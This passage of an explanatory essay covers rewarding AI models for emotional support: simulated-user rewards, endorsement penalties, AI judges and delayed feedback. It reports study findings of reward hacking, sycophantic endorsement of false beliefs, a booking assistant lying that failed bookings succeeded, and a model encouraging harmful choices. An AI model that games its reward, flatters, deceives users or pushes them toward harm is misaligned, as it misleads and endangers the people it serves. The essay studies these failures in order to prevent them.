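A developer can also reward a model for how the recipient feels. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried this with simulated users in *RLVER*. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, played each user, who had a personality, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 updated the user's emotion score (0 to 100). The reward was the final score.

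A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved its score on a benchmark of such conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best commercial models of mid-2025. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Longer replies didn't explain the improvement, and the model lost little of its ability in mathematics and coding.

This approach has an advantage over onlookers' ratings. The simulated user has a hidden intention, so the model has something definite to find out, and the user can reward it for noticing what a panel of raters might have missed. The user can also respond over several turns and correct a wrong guess. But the reward is only as realistic as the simulation. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the score follows from explicit reasoning about the user's situation, but that reasoning can be consistent without matching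 how a real person would feel.

DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and the benchmark, so part of the improvement may come from learning which replies DeepSeek-V3 tends to rate highly. When the researchers made the simulated users more reserved and demanding, the trained model's score dropped from 79.2 to a still respectable 59.6. Training also raised the model's score for casual conversation from 37.8 to 62.1. But DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulator throughout, so these tests provide little evidence about whether real people would feel better.

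There are also signs that the simulated users rewarded comfort fairly cheaply. In one version, the model had to reason about the user's feelings before each reply. Without that step, Wang and colleagues found that models drifted towards generic lines such as "I'm here for you", yet one of them still scored 61.7. (An AI judge did find that it had become better at practical suggestions.)

As training went on, the model that reasoned first used more praise and more of what the researchers call "deep empathy", while advice remained rare. Deep empathy here includes agreeing with the user's view, so the increase could mean better understanding, more endorsement or both. The rarity of advice is also a reason for doubt, because practical suggestions improved how real people felt in the Manchester and Durham studies.

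Later work has tried to make such rewards harder to exploit. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that using a reward model that gave each empathetic reply a single numerical score led to severe reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what the rewards are meant to encourage. Training was more stable when the reward model compared replies with reference answers and gave a pass or fail. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that writes a new scoring guide for each turn, because the support a person needs may change during a conversation. Adding it to RLVER improved scores from three AI judges on three benchmarks. The paper warns that such a reward could make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and the judges' scores can't distinguish between the two.

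### Scoring comfort and endorsement separately

Each proposed remedy corrects some of the raters' errors and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | Errors it can remove | Errors it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for comfort and endorsement | Approving of endorsement because the reply is comforting | Missing subtle endorsement |
| Expert rubrics | Overlooking things that professionals know to look for | Misreadings that experts share |
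| AI judges | Tiredness and carelessness | Mistakes that come from the judge or its instructions |
| Delayed user ratings | Approval that users later regret | False beliefs that users never discover |
| Outcome-based rewards | Failing to see why a reply helps | Ignoring harm that the outcome doesn't measure |

*Position* (2026) argues that when preference labels reward affirmation, models learn to confuse empathic support with endorsement. Scoring the two separately addresses this. Because soothing and endorsement barely correlated in the replies that Chi and colleagues studied, a developer should be able to reduce endorsement without losing much soothing. The two scores could also come from different people, with recipients rating whether they felt understood and trained raters checking whether the reply presented a guess about someone else as fact.

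The simplest way to use the second score is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every endorsing reply. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the earlier example, this penalty equals the reward gap of 0.20, and the model still writes the agreeing reply 50% of the time after training. The penalty does not correct a starting model that already endorses too often.

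The penalty also depends on detecting endorsement reliably. If a detector always misses the same kinds of endorsing reply, perhaps because they are subtly worded, those replies keep their advantage of 0.20, and training moves the model towards them.

| Share of endorsing replies that the detector catches | Endorsing replies after training |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 60% | 96% |
| 95% | 79% |
| All | 50% |

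The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study caught 60% of the endorsements that both experts had marked. A detector that caught the same share would achieve almost nothing if its misses were systematic. Random misses would be far less harmful, because the detector would catch each kind of reply some of the time, and a larger penalty could compensate for the misses. Developers therefore need to know which endorsements a detector misses as well as how many.

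Shapira and colleagues have tested the predicted direction of change, but they haven't trained a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several replies. Their penalty applies only to agreement with beliefs known to be false. In emotional support, it is rarely certain that a belief is false, so penalising claims to know the sister's motives would be safer than penalising taking the writer's side.

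### Experts and AI judges as sources of reward

Expert rubrics can teach a model to avoid things that lay raters often miss or like, such as endorsement. About 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised task, according to research that Jafari and colleagues cite, so a few clinicians could shape the support that millions of people receive.

When experts disagree, training on their ratings can nearly erase the minority's judgment. If 55% of clinicians prefer a reply that reminds users they are talking to an AI, training can make the model include that reminder almost always. Training a separate reward model for each clinical outlook would keep the minority's judgment available.

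AI judges can apply a rubric to far more replies than experts could read. A judge that scores every reply too high by the same amount does no harm in training, because only the differences between scores matter. Errors that vary from reply to reply are more serious, because training favors the replies with the highest scores. If the quality of replies and the judge's errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, and a developer generates many replies and keeps the one with the highest score, error will account for half of that reply's expected lead in score over the average reply.

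Averaging several of a judge's scores reduces only random error. If the judge consistently overrates a certain style, training will teach the model that style. AI judges agree poorly with experts on whether a reply dismisses someone's feelings, so a model trained on their scores could become more dismissive without losing much reward.

Williams and colleagues tested AI judges as a safeguard by having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In one setting, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and began talking users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's scores on standard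 safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

Developers therefore need to check a judge's reliability on replies from the newly trained model as well as on existing replies, because the new model's replies are the most likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Preferably, they should check the new replies with experts who didn't write the rubric.

### Later ratings and outcomes

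After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Collecting ratings later should reduce some errors. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, much of the relationship-seeking model's extra appeal had worn off after 20 sessions, so later ratings would have given it less of an advantage.

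Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that delayed ratings would help when users regret sending a message, since they could report that regret if asked a week later. Delayed ratings probably wouldn't help when users had adopted a false belief, since most still held it and might give the same reply a thumbs-up again. The researchers observed regret only when users mentioned it in the same conversation, so a study that asked everyone later would probably find more.

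Delaying feedback can also create an incentive for the model to encourage harmful decisions. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, users decided whether to do something harmful before giving their delayed feedback, and those who went ahead had a good experience at first. The model learned to play down the risks and encourage the harmful choice. The researchers admit that this set-up was unrealistic, but the problem could arise wherever a bad decision still feels good when the developer collects feedback.

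Rewarding models for users' outcomes would give training the main advantage of trials, because a model could learn to give good support even if nobody recognised it as good. No experiment described here has trained a model on real people's later symptoms or relationships, and the simulated emotions in RLVER are a distant substitute for those outcomes. Rewarding a model for reducing reported symptoms could also encourage it to offer users false reassurance shortly before they fill in a questionnaire.

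The larger obstacle is that developers who know how a person fared over a month still can't tell much about which of several hundred replies helped. They could train a reward model to predict from conversations who will recover, but it might only learn to recognise people who were going to recover anyway, such as those who write hopefully.

A more practical use of outcomes would be to set the weights of the other rewards. A developer could randomly assign users to versions of a model with different penalties for endorsement, follow them for several months, and keep the penalty under which users and their relationships fared best. Experts or AI judges would still score individual replies. A trial large enough to detect small effects would be expensive for a research group but manageable for a company with millions of users.
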